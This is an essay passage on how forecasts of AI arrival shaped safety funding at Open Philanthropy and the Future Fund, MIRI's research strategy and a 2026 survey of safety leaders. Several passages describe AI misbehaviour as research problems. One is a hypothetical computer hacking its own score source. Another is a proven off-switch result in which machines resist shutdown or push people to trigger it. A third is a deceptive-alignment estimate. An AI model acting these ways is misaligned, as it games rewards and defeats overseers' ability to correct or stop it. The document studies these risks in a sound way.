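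Karnofsky said his estimate could have been well below 10% if the list had been longer and more varied, or if the researchers had given lower odds themselves. But the list did not look especially long, many of the problems seemed to have overlapping solutions, and extensions of deep learning might solve several of them. He admitted that this was thin evidence for a large programme. The conversations were undocumented, the advisers were not a representative sample, and he did not expect to convince outsiders. Still, the advisers' main idea, that a few general methods might take AI a long way, has held up much better than Ng's expectation of significantly different algorithms.

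Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, or how much good more work would do. The forecast affected importance and tractability. Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the stakes were so much higher than in any US policy issue the organisation had taken on that they outweighed a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years" discount. He chose twenty years because philanthropists often build up a field slowly, so a need that far away can already be urgent. The case for neglectedness did not depend on a date. Few large private donors other than Elon Musk were interested, and machine learning researchers had little academic career incentive to take up the subject.

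Karnofsky's biggest reservation had been tractability. He had put significant weight on the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that today's technical work would be irrelevant. This was also Ng's better reason for doubting early safety work. Karnofsky gave two reasons for changing his mind. He had learned of technical problems that he thought worth working on however long transformative AI took to arrive. The argument is also weaker if transformative AI might come within twenty years, because the methods will have had less time to change. In the model from the first section, the forecast therefore raised S, the share of the risk that the work could remove, as well as P, the probability of arrival.

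Karnofsky also wrote that if the chance of transformative AI within twenty years had been negligible, the cause would still have been important enough to be a focus area, but not such a high priority. In 2016, higher priority mostly meant more senior staff time, which was scarcer than money.

A 10% chance is also compatible with a late median. Karnofsky thought transformative AI might well be more than a century away, and he found it plausible that Ng was right about certain forms of advanced AI. The two men could have agreed about much of the probability distribution and still disagreed about how to act on a 10% chance. Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", which accepts that many grants will fail if a few succeed on a very large scale. This is an attitude to risk, and better forecasting will not settle whether a donor should share it.

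### The first grants and MIRI

Open Philanthropy's first grant in the area funded part of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme. In 2016 it gave about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. In 2017 it committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

MIRI, which had worked on the problem for longer than any of them, received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2016. Open Philanthropy published an unusually frank review with the grant. Its technical advisers and several outside academics had read MIRI's papers, most of them mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should behave, and the review expressed strong reservations about the quality and relevance of the research. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, partly because it was unsure of its own judgment on a subject with few qualified judges, and partly because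 MIRI had done so much to interest others in the problem. Both organizations also thought AGI already deserved attention, and that agreement helped MIRI get the grant despite the reservations about its work.

The funder's concern for its reputation may also have affected the size of the grant. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked for evidence against his view of Open Philanthropy. One commenter recalled that, according to its grant report, the organisation could have given MIRI up to $1.5 million but chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. The same commenter repeated a rumour that academics had told Open Philanthropy's staff that MIRI were cranks and bad to be associated with. If that is right, the funder was doing boundary-work, keeping its distance from MIRI to protect the standing of the rest of the field. But this is hearsay,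 and another commenter disputed how much it showed.

### Biological anchors

Open Philanthropy's staff continued to work on timelines. Their best-known forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and when someone could afford that much. The amount needed falls as researchers find better algorithms, and the amount companies can buy grows as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Transformative AI becomes likely once a company can buy as much computation as the training needs.

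The hard part is the starting point, because nobody has trained such a model. Cotra took her guesses from biology. Each "anchor" is a hypothesis about how much computation training would take, counted in single arithmetic operations. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post quotes her assumptions:

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median operations needed with 2020 algorithms | With 2100 algorithms |
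|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The learning a human brain does while growing up | 10^28 | 10^26 |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network comparable to the brain, with quick feedback | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 |
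| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with very slow feedback | 10^38 | 10^34 |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10^36 |

The "horizon" is roughly how long a model must work on a task before it gets feedback on how well it did. Under the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for training every two years, up to about a thousandfold improvement. Ten halvings make a factor of 1,024, so algorithms would reach that limit in about twenty years. Any further progress would have to come from cheaper chips and bigger budgets.

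Cotra weighted the anchors and reached a median of about 2050. The top and bottom rows differed by a factor of ten trillion, so the answer depended heavily on the weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, praised the framework as the best available but thought she had put too much weight on the large requirements. He used the same framework to argue for AGI around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if one method can produce either 2030 or 2050, people are choosing parameters to match an intuition they already had. He also rejected the premise, arguing that engineers need not build intelligence the way nature did.

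One defender of the method, a former researcher at the Berkeley center, called it the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others that people have tried. He thought its main mistake was leaving out the help AI would give to AI research before it became transformative. Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson included that effect in a 2023 report and got earlier dates. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median ten years earlier, to 2040, according to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Ajeya Cotra*. That is a larger change in two years than one would hope for from an estimate based on so much work.

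### Did the forecast control the grants?

Yudkowsky charged that Open Philanthropy's late dates for advanced AI and low estimates of its danger had determined what it funded. He took as typical of its thinking Cotra's 2050 median and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled its staff telling him that MIRI would have to address these views if it wanted money. He compared the funder to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of trouble by next week while someone else is trying to get people to the lifeboats.

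Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* presents Cotra's report alongside others and says that the organisation has no "institutional view". One of the other reports, also by Davidson, set aside the technical details of AI and reasoned from how long other ambitious research projects have taken. It gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, slightly less than the 10% that Karnofsky had given a less demanding milestone. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before taking a senior post at the funder, also wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy had no single view, and said that he had been among the pessimists since 2010.

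The former Berkeley researcher agreed with Yudkowsky that "about 30 years, about 10%" fairly summarised the organisation's views on arrival and risk in 2020. He did not think these views had affected technical grants much, because people who believe in a range of dates usually act on the early ones, when they expect their work to matter most. Another commenter believed that most of the AI safety money had gone to work on scenarios with earlier arrival and higher risk than those averages, and cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement as proof that the organisation had based its strategy on the early dates.

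This seems the better reading of the documents, since a funder that acted on a 2050 median would have had little reason to put so much senior staff time into AI in 2016. Grantees could still have adjusted their beliefs to suit the organisation, which is the wider charge against it. The former Berkeley researcher remembers his frustration when someone at Open Philanthropy wouldn't give him an opinion because they didn't want grantees to copy it. Yudkowsky answered that nobody needs to be told, since applicants know "where their bread is buttered" and funders choose people they find reasonable. All of this comes from the memories of people who gave, received or wanted the money.

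### From $168 million to $1 billion

An analysis on the forum LessWrong, which Longterm Wiki (2026) quotes, put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million, or 12% of the $2.8 billion it had donated. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, publishes totals that also cover security and field-building (training and recruiting people). According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving.

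The head of this programme gives shorter timelines as the first reason for the speed, citing expert views, progress in coding agents and AI companies' revenue. The shorter timelines have changed how the organisation works as well as how much it spends. One team now plans only for scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within the next few years. A typical grant needs active approval from one person besides its investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute 12 days after his first conversation with the funder.

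Shorter timelines probably account for only part of the growth in AI grants, since more money was arriving and biosecurity grants grew at a similar rate. The programme's head also expects a wave of new donations, wants organisations to be ready to use them well, and thinks most of the work would be worth doing even on long timelines. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. Its biosecurity grants grew about fivefold, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million by the late summer of 2026, while AI grants were on course to grow about sixfold. The two are linked, however, since AI may make biological weapons easier to build.

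Coefficient Giving no longer dominates the field to the same extent. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who want to apply for grants or give money, sets out rough estimates for the main donors:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
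| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of these figures are guesses from public information, and the bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the organisation's own. If the figures are about right, Coefficient Giving's share of the total fell from nearly three-quarters to a little over half, while the total more than tripled.

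Other foundations pay for most philanthropic work on AI ethics and the public interest. In 2017 a group that included the Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network set up a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based mainly at Harvard and MIT. The largest commitment since then is Humanity AI, announced in October 2025, in which ten foundations led by MacArthur and Omidyar promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, labour, culture and security. Spread evenly, that would be $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. This comparison leaves out universities and public research agencies, which also fund a good deal of work on fairness and accountability.

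A donor who funds work on biased hiring software does so because people are using the software now. News that AGI may come in 2033 instead of 2050 does not make that work more valuable, but it can double the value of safety research in a donor's calculations. Shorter forecasts can therefore widen the funding gap between the two kinds of work, even if nobody's values change.

The forecast has also influenced programmes that have little to do with loss of control. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme of $10 million to $30 million on global health in an era of transformative AI, particularly in poorer countries. Transformative AI is part of the programme's premise, although an ethics researcher might well have proposed a programme about who gains and who loses from AI without it.

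### Two contests for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had put up the fund's money. Nick Beckstead, announcing the prize, wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on a few very difficult judgments that others had not examined enough. He thought it quite possible that all the AI work was "a misguided sideshow". The fund published its probabilities and the size of the change that would win:

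| Proposition | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Human extinction or a drastic loss of potential through loss of control, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

AGI here meant that for any job a person can do, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. The estimates were Beckstead's own, and he described them as fair betting odds without a detailed model behind them.

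At least on paper, the fund cared as much about conditional risk as about timelines. It offered the same prize for roughly the same proportional change in either, which is consistent with the model in the first section. The lower threshold halves the estimate in the first row, from 20% to 10%, and slightly more than halves the one in the second, from 15% to 7%. The upper thresholds are about 2.3 times the original estimates in both rows.

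Beckstead also wanted to test the belief that had once held Karnofsky back. People sometimes told the fund that its speculation about AI was silly and that experts could easily explain why if they took the time. A $1.5 million prize would give those experts a reason to do so. Since entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, the fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events, to review some entries. If the panel thought an entry deserved a top prize and the fund disagreed, the fund would still pay at least $200,000.

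FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest closed, and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody learned the result. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with smaller prizes. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000. The judges looked for new considerations about timelines and risk, and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

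Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes for an economic argument about timelines. They reasoned that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high, because people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or kill them. Rates were not high, so investors did not seem to expect either outcome within thirty years. The argument shows what investors believed, but it is evidence about AI only to the extent that they had thought about it.

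The other five winners all wrote about the danger from AI. Quintin Pope, who won the other first prize, disputed a common analogy with evolution, in which AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead, as humans' did compared with other animals, and its training in good behaviour no longer works. Pope argued that humans leapt ahead once each generation could pass on what it had learned, and that AI training has no similar obstacle whose removal would cause such a leap. David Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal, at under 1% by default, because a model would probably understand what its trainers wanted before it had long-term goals of its own. Zach Freitas-Groff used classes of comparable past events to estimate the risk, Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates argued that averaging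 over uncertain estimates hides how many plausible scenarios have a low risk.

The most extreme entry on timelines, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, did not win. It put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. They multiplied ten probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded, including 60% for inventing the necessary algorithms, 16% for getting the running cost below $25 an hour, and 70% for war not derailing progress. Even someone who gave each of the ten steps a 70% chance would end up below 3%. People who break an event into many stages tend to give each stage too low a probability, or to overlook other routes to the same result, and multiplication compounds the error. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about Carlsmith's 5%. But a forecaster who skips the steps can easily forget that chips, power and robots all have to arrive in time.

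When announcing the winners, Schukraft mentioned no change in Open Philanthropy's forecasts or grants as a result of the contest, and warned readers not to take the winners as a guide to what it wanted to fund. A separate award was a clearer sign that dissent could bring in money. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on existential risk, and called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. It had already recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research.

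### Who decides which forecasts are serious

Critics from outside the field think that contests like these strengthen the community that runs them. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They say it sustains itself through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Members then take the community's ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations. UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk in which Shazeda Ahmed would explain how speculation about AGI went from a niche thought experiment to a premise that policymakers treat as inevitable. The notes to her interview on the podcast Computer Says Maybe describe a community propped up by a "spiral of reproduced urgency".

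Open Philanthropy's history supports much of this description. Karnofsky's 10% came largely from three friends, two of whom later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Cotra's report became the forecast that others had to argue with. Many of the people who judged, funded and built on this work knew one another. Outside checks were also rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, but where such checks are missing, a large funder's good opinion is likely to count for more.

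The funder paid people to prove it wrong, which is a good answer to the charge that it wanted agreement. Few foundations give prizes to essays arguing that the danger they spend money on is under 1% likely, and Beckstead offered more for changing his mind than most researchers earn in a decade. The critics also disagree about the direction of the bias. Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy's money made late dates for AGI respectable, while Ahmed and colleagues worry that money from such donors made the whole idea of an approaching AGI respectable.

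But the contests covered only disagreements about the forecast. Every large threshold in the Future Fund's table is a probability of AGI or of catastrophe following from it, the P and C of the model. Nobody could meet one by arguing that people whom AI harms today have a stronger claim on the money, or that a few donors should not make such decisions for everyone. Beckstead advised entrants to write like analytic philosophers and to put numbers on their beliefs, and the rules asked them to post or link their work on one of three forums the community already used. These are reasonable ways to improve a forecast, but they also required critics to accept the terms of the debate to take part. Ahmed and colleagues are most convincing on this point.

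It is harder to tell how much of the community's agreement came from money. The former Berkeley researcher thought people deferred to Open Philanthropy mainly because of its reputation for good thinking, and observed that Yudkowsky's followers deferred to him although he had no grants to give. The larger number of donors in 2026 may not bring much more variety of opinion. Nearly all the donors in the bulletin already think advanced AI may be dangerous, and the newest large donor, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in a company trying to build it.

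## Theory or experiment: how timelines divide safety researchers who share a goal

People who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic still disagree about what to study. In one of the oldest such disputes, researchers at MIRI wanted a mathematical theory of reasoning and goals before anyone built AGI, while researchers such as Paul Christiano wanted to make familiar kinds of machine learning safe. Both sides thought that losing control of AI could end humanity's future, and both built careers around preventing that. Since they had much the same values, their disagreement probably came from their forecasts or their beliefs about what research could achieve.

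### Agent foundations

In its agent foundations programme, MIRI tried to work out mathematically what it would take for an agent to reason well and keep to the goal its designers intended. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explained the approach through the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by searching the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but with Shannon's description programmers could understand what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence still lacked a comparable description.

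MIRI (2015) illustrated the gap with an imaginary computer the size of Jupiter, whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to maximise a score that someone sent to the computer, programmers would know in principle how to use that much computing power. The computer could treat every possible program as a hypothesis about its surroundings, discard those that contradict its observations, and take the actions that the rest predict will score highest. It would then probably break into whatever produces the score and change it. To pursue diamond itself, the computer would have to identify what represents carbon atoms in its hypotheses, and nobody knew how to make it do that. It would also have to keep recognising diamond after discovering that atoms are made of smaller particles.

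Another problem was how to build a machine that lets people correct it. Burden and colleagues describe a result that Nate Soares and others proved about an off switch. If designers assign too little value to shutdown, the machine will resist it. If they assign too much, the machine will try to make people press the switch. If they make the machine exactly indifferent to shutdown, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things turn out very well.

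Soares and Fallenstein expected their theoretical results to help whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or a hundred, because almost any advanced system would face the same problems. But a theory that applies to every AGI is of little use if researchers finish it after someone builds the first one. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about the work's relevance. Daniel Dewey, who worked there, reported that more than 100 hours of trying to write a fuller case for it had not produced one that persuaded him.

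### Prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Christiano, who later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, argued for starting with existing methods. He called AGI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. People might build it by enlarging and refining known kinds of machine learning, and he thought nobody would know how to align it, that is, how to make it do what people want. Research on that problem, called prosaic alignment, gave an answer to Ng's complaint that safety researchers were trying to protect people from a machine of unknown design, since a rough version of the design might already exist.

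Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, which he considered ample reason to prepare for it. He also thought the problem was nearly as easy to work on in 2016 as it would be once the machine existed. Researchers would not know some details of the design, but he argued that this could reduce their productivity only so much. If the right approach depends entirely on which of several designs is built, and the likeliest has a one in four chance, a researcher who assumes that design has a one in four chance of doing useful work. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make her at most four times as productive.

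Some MIRI researchers thought prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align, and that people needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence first. Christiano answered that it is very hard to be confident that nobody will ever solve a problem. He added that strong evidence for MIRI's view would be extremely valuable, because AI developers would then know they had to coordinate instead of counting on a late technical fix.

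Christiano and MIRI disagreed mainly about what research could achieve, and their forecasts were not far apart. Christiano saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years if prosaic AGI was possible, while MIRI's researchers in 2017 gave medium-to-high probability to scenarios in which AGI had not arrived by 2035. Christiano also wrote that the alignment methods he found appealing needed some good ideas before anyone would know which experiments to run, so he was not simply on the side of experiment.

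### When an hour of research is worth most

Timelines can affect which research is worth doing, even for people who agree about everything else. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives the general argument. People can't see far ahead clearly, so research on a distant danger may address the wrong problem, or one that somebody else would have solved anyway, which is a reason to wait. But changing a field's direction, learning skills and recruiting people are worth more when done early, because they pay off over many years.

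Ord applied this to AI using the median dates from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away. Over that period, he thought, an hour of specific research done now could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as an hour done later. He also thought an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work by other people.

Long timelines also help research that has to proceed in stages. A theorem may depend on an earlier one, so hiring twice as many mathematicians will not necessarily halve the time needed. Ord called this "serial depth" and was less certain of it than of his other considerations, since examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough. If timelines are long, his argument therefore supports training people more clearly than it supports theory. He did allow for early research that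 would make the subject academically credible enough to attract mainstream researchers, which is roughly what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did two years later.

To see how much the date can matter, suppose a theoretical programme needs 15 years and is worth nothing until it is finished. Carla thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will come later than that, and Dev thinks there is a 20% chance, so the programme is worth 3.5 times as much to Carla as to Dev. They could instead run experiments that would be useful after three years. Both think the theory would remove three times as much risk as the experiments if each is ready in time.

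| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI comes after 15 years | 70% | 20% |
| Chance that AGI comes in 3 to 15 years | 25% | 60% |
| Value of theory | 0.70 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.20 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Value of experiments | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Value of experiments if work counts ten times as much when AGI comes within 15 years | 0.25 × 10 + 0.70 = 3.2 | 0.60 × 10 + 0.20 = 6.2 |

On the simple calculation, Carla should choose theory and Dev should choose experiments, even though they agree about values, the danger and what each programme could do.

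The last row of the table adds one of Christiano's arguments. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, because people will have spent less time on the problem by then, and early hours usually achieve more than later ones. If Carla accepts this, she should also choose experiments, even though she still thinks AGI will probably take longer than 15 years. Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly when it acted on a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. People with very different timelines can agree about what to do if they each work where their effort will make the most difference.

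However, Christiano's factor of ten was only a rough guess. If it were five, experiments would be worth 1.95 to Carla and she would go back to theory. The example also undervalues unfinished theory, since a few good concepts may help engineers see what could go wrong.

### MIRI changes its mind, several times

MIRI's history is a better test than a comparison between MIRI and Christiano, because it shows what one group with stable values did as its timelines shortened. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a second agenda that the group started in 2016 in case AGI resembled the machine learning systems of the day. The following year, its senior staff concluded that AGI might come sooner than they had thought. They were impressed that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within months, without any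 large conceptual advance.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) concluded that shorter timelines changed which research would produce useful results before AGI, and made AGI more likely to share features with existing systems. Shorter timelines also left less time for new organisations to appear, so MIRI put more effort into its relationships with groups such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

But MIRI's next large programme, described in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), was a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" rather than prosaic alignment. Modern machine learning relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors, and MIRI wanted an alternative that people could understand and align from the start. The work involved more software and experiment than agent foundations did, but its success still depended on someone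 finding a new way to build AGI. Shorter timelines had led MIRI to do more engineering, but its leaders were still not persuaded that ordinary machine learning could be made safe.

MIRI kept most of this research private, partly because publishing it might bring AGI closer and leave less time for alignment. Secrecy was consistent with its forecast, but outsiders could not judge the work, which made it harder for the programme to gain scientific standing.

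In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. His reasons for stopping included the difficulty of alignment and the expected date of AGI, since slow work was not worth continuing under a deadline. Some staff still hoped to rescue the project, but that would take time away from looking for something better.

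The 2017 project failed, but MIRI kept supporting agent foundations. Progress there had also been slow on some problems closely tied to the danger. On a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), Soares rated progress on making agents tolerate their designers' mistakes at 1 in both 2015 and 2016. He rated progress on reasoning about unproved mathematics and about a world that contains the reasoner at 5 in both years. Evan Hubinger, another MIRI researcher, spent much of 2020 comparing 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of which used prosaic methods.

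In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, with the aim of getting governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, which made their short timelines look even worse. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of 9 years to AGI and a mean of 14.6, with one outlier at 52. But the leaders also said that the field had made little technical progress and was mostly working on the wrong things. They added that the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction better than expected, and that government action that had seemed hopeless before was now plausible.

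In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had become pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment "in time". By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Both phrases combine a belief about when advanced AI will arrive with one about how long alignment will take to solve, as did Muehlhauser's 2014 case for starting early.

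Lisa Thiergart, who also worked at MIRI, added a dissent to the strategy update. She supported a push for regulation in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted more experimental staff. In her view, evidence that could convince government advisers and AI companies was scarcer than arguments for the public. She disagreed with her colleagues about where MIRI could have the most influence, and did not appeal to a different date for AGI.

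The Agent Foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. Of its decisions, MIRI attributed this one most directly to timelines. AI was advancing quickly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic that the team's kind of work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Abram Demski, a team member, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been unemployed for over a month and had not yet found a grant.

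Readers of the announcement pointed out that MIRI was campaigning for a long halt to AI development, which would give researchers the years that theory needs. One commenter asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor the team so that its work would be ready. Another argued that the goal should be to maximise the length of any delay multiplied by the rate at which people learn about alignment, since a year's delay achieves little if nobody learns anything during it. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, although he thought the work was worth having.

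Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further in the strategy update. They thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. A longer timeline alone would not resolve that concern. The deadline may explain why MIRI gave up on its research when it did, but its leaders also thought the problem was too hard for the people working on it.

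Another MIRI employee, speaking personally, later defended the old programme in a discussion of the organisation's fundraising (MIRI, 2025). The employee said that agent foundations had been a "slam dunk at the time" and that its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Some newer theory is closer to prosaic alignment. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* sets out a line of research for the British government's AI Security Institute on how training shapes how models behave in new situations. This work concerns existing systems, so researchers can apply partial results without waiting for a new kind of AI.

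### What 59 safety leaders thought in 2026

A survey from February 2026 can be used to look for the same pattern in a larger group. Its 59 respondents were invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Respondents' 50% dates ranged from 2027 to 2045.

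Respondents also estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25%, but individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. People with later timelines tended to give lower estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), with timelines accounting for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With so few respondents, it could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

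Almost all of these people expected AGI well before 2100, so differences in their timelines had little direct effect on how likely they thought it was to arrive by then. They disagreed mainly about how great the risk would be if it did. Someone who expects AGI in 2031 may put the risk higher because researchers will have less time to prepare, but that evidently explains only a small part of why estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

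Timelines were more clearly linked to how people wanted to spend money and effort. The survey asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this risk, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. People with broadly similar values but different timelines therefore disagreed about resources, as the timeline explanation predicts. However, the two groups may also have differed in how dangerous they thought AI was, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of that belief from the effect of timelines.

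The group as a whole was keener on preventing people from using AI to seize power, which it rated +0.78 on average. When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14. Many respondents had therefore moved in the same direction as MIRI, although most were less pessimistic.

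Critics objected to the sample as soon as the results appeared. One argued that the organisers had invited people who already agreed with a particular set of ideas, given them essays by prominent proponents of those ideas urging more attention to human takeover, and then presented the answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another critic named five groups whose views the meeting might miss, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

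Selection also narrows the range of dates, because people who think AGI is very far away seldom become leaders in AI safety. Half of the respondents gave a date between 2031 and 2036. A sample with such a narrow range is of little use for comparing someone who expects AGI in 2100 with someone who expects it in 2030.

The question about resources was ambiguous too. Respondents could take "more" to mean that the whole field should grow, or assume a fixed budget in which more for one risk means less for another. An average of −0.14 could therefore mean that they thought misaligned AI was unimportant, or only that it already got a larger share than other dangers. This ambiguity is less likely to explain the difference between the two timeline groups, unless people with later timelines were also more likely to assume a fixed budget.

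### Should researchers plan for an early arrival?

By 2026 part of the field was organising around short timelines, including the team at Coefficient Giving that plans only for transformative AI within a few years. Christiano's argument about where effort counts most supports this focus. So does MIRI's observation that fewer new organisations will have time to join, which gives the existing ones more influence.

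The argument for keeping some long-term research is that even people known for short timelines are very unsure of them. In January 2026, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 10% chance that artificial superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland's range was 2028 to 2165. Attendees who wrote essays for the summit broadly agreed that being ready for several futures matters more than predicting which one will happen.

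A field that prepares only for the next three years will also train few people for the following ten. Ord had advised spending the decade after 2014 largely building up people and resources, yet the summit essays still named a shortage of talent, not money, as the field's main constraint. One respondent wanted to focus less on beginners and more on recruiting experienced people who could start and lead organisations. This is a sensible compromise if AGI may be close, because experienced people need less training.

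AI may do much of the remaining research, which would weaken the case against slow theoretical programmes. In the example above, suppose that people do the first five years of the work and AI completes the other ten years' worth in one. If Dev gives a 55% chance that AGI will come after those six years, then by the simple calculation theory is worth 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 to him, about twice as much as experiments. One commenter on the Agent Foundations team's departure wanted its research kept alive so that it would be ready when AI could help. AI is already good at proving theorems, but much of MIRI's difficulty was in finding the right definitions, which are harder to check than proofs.

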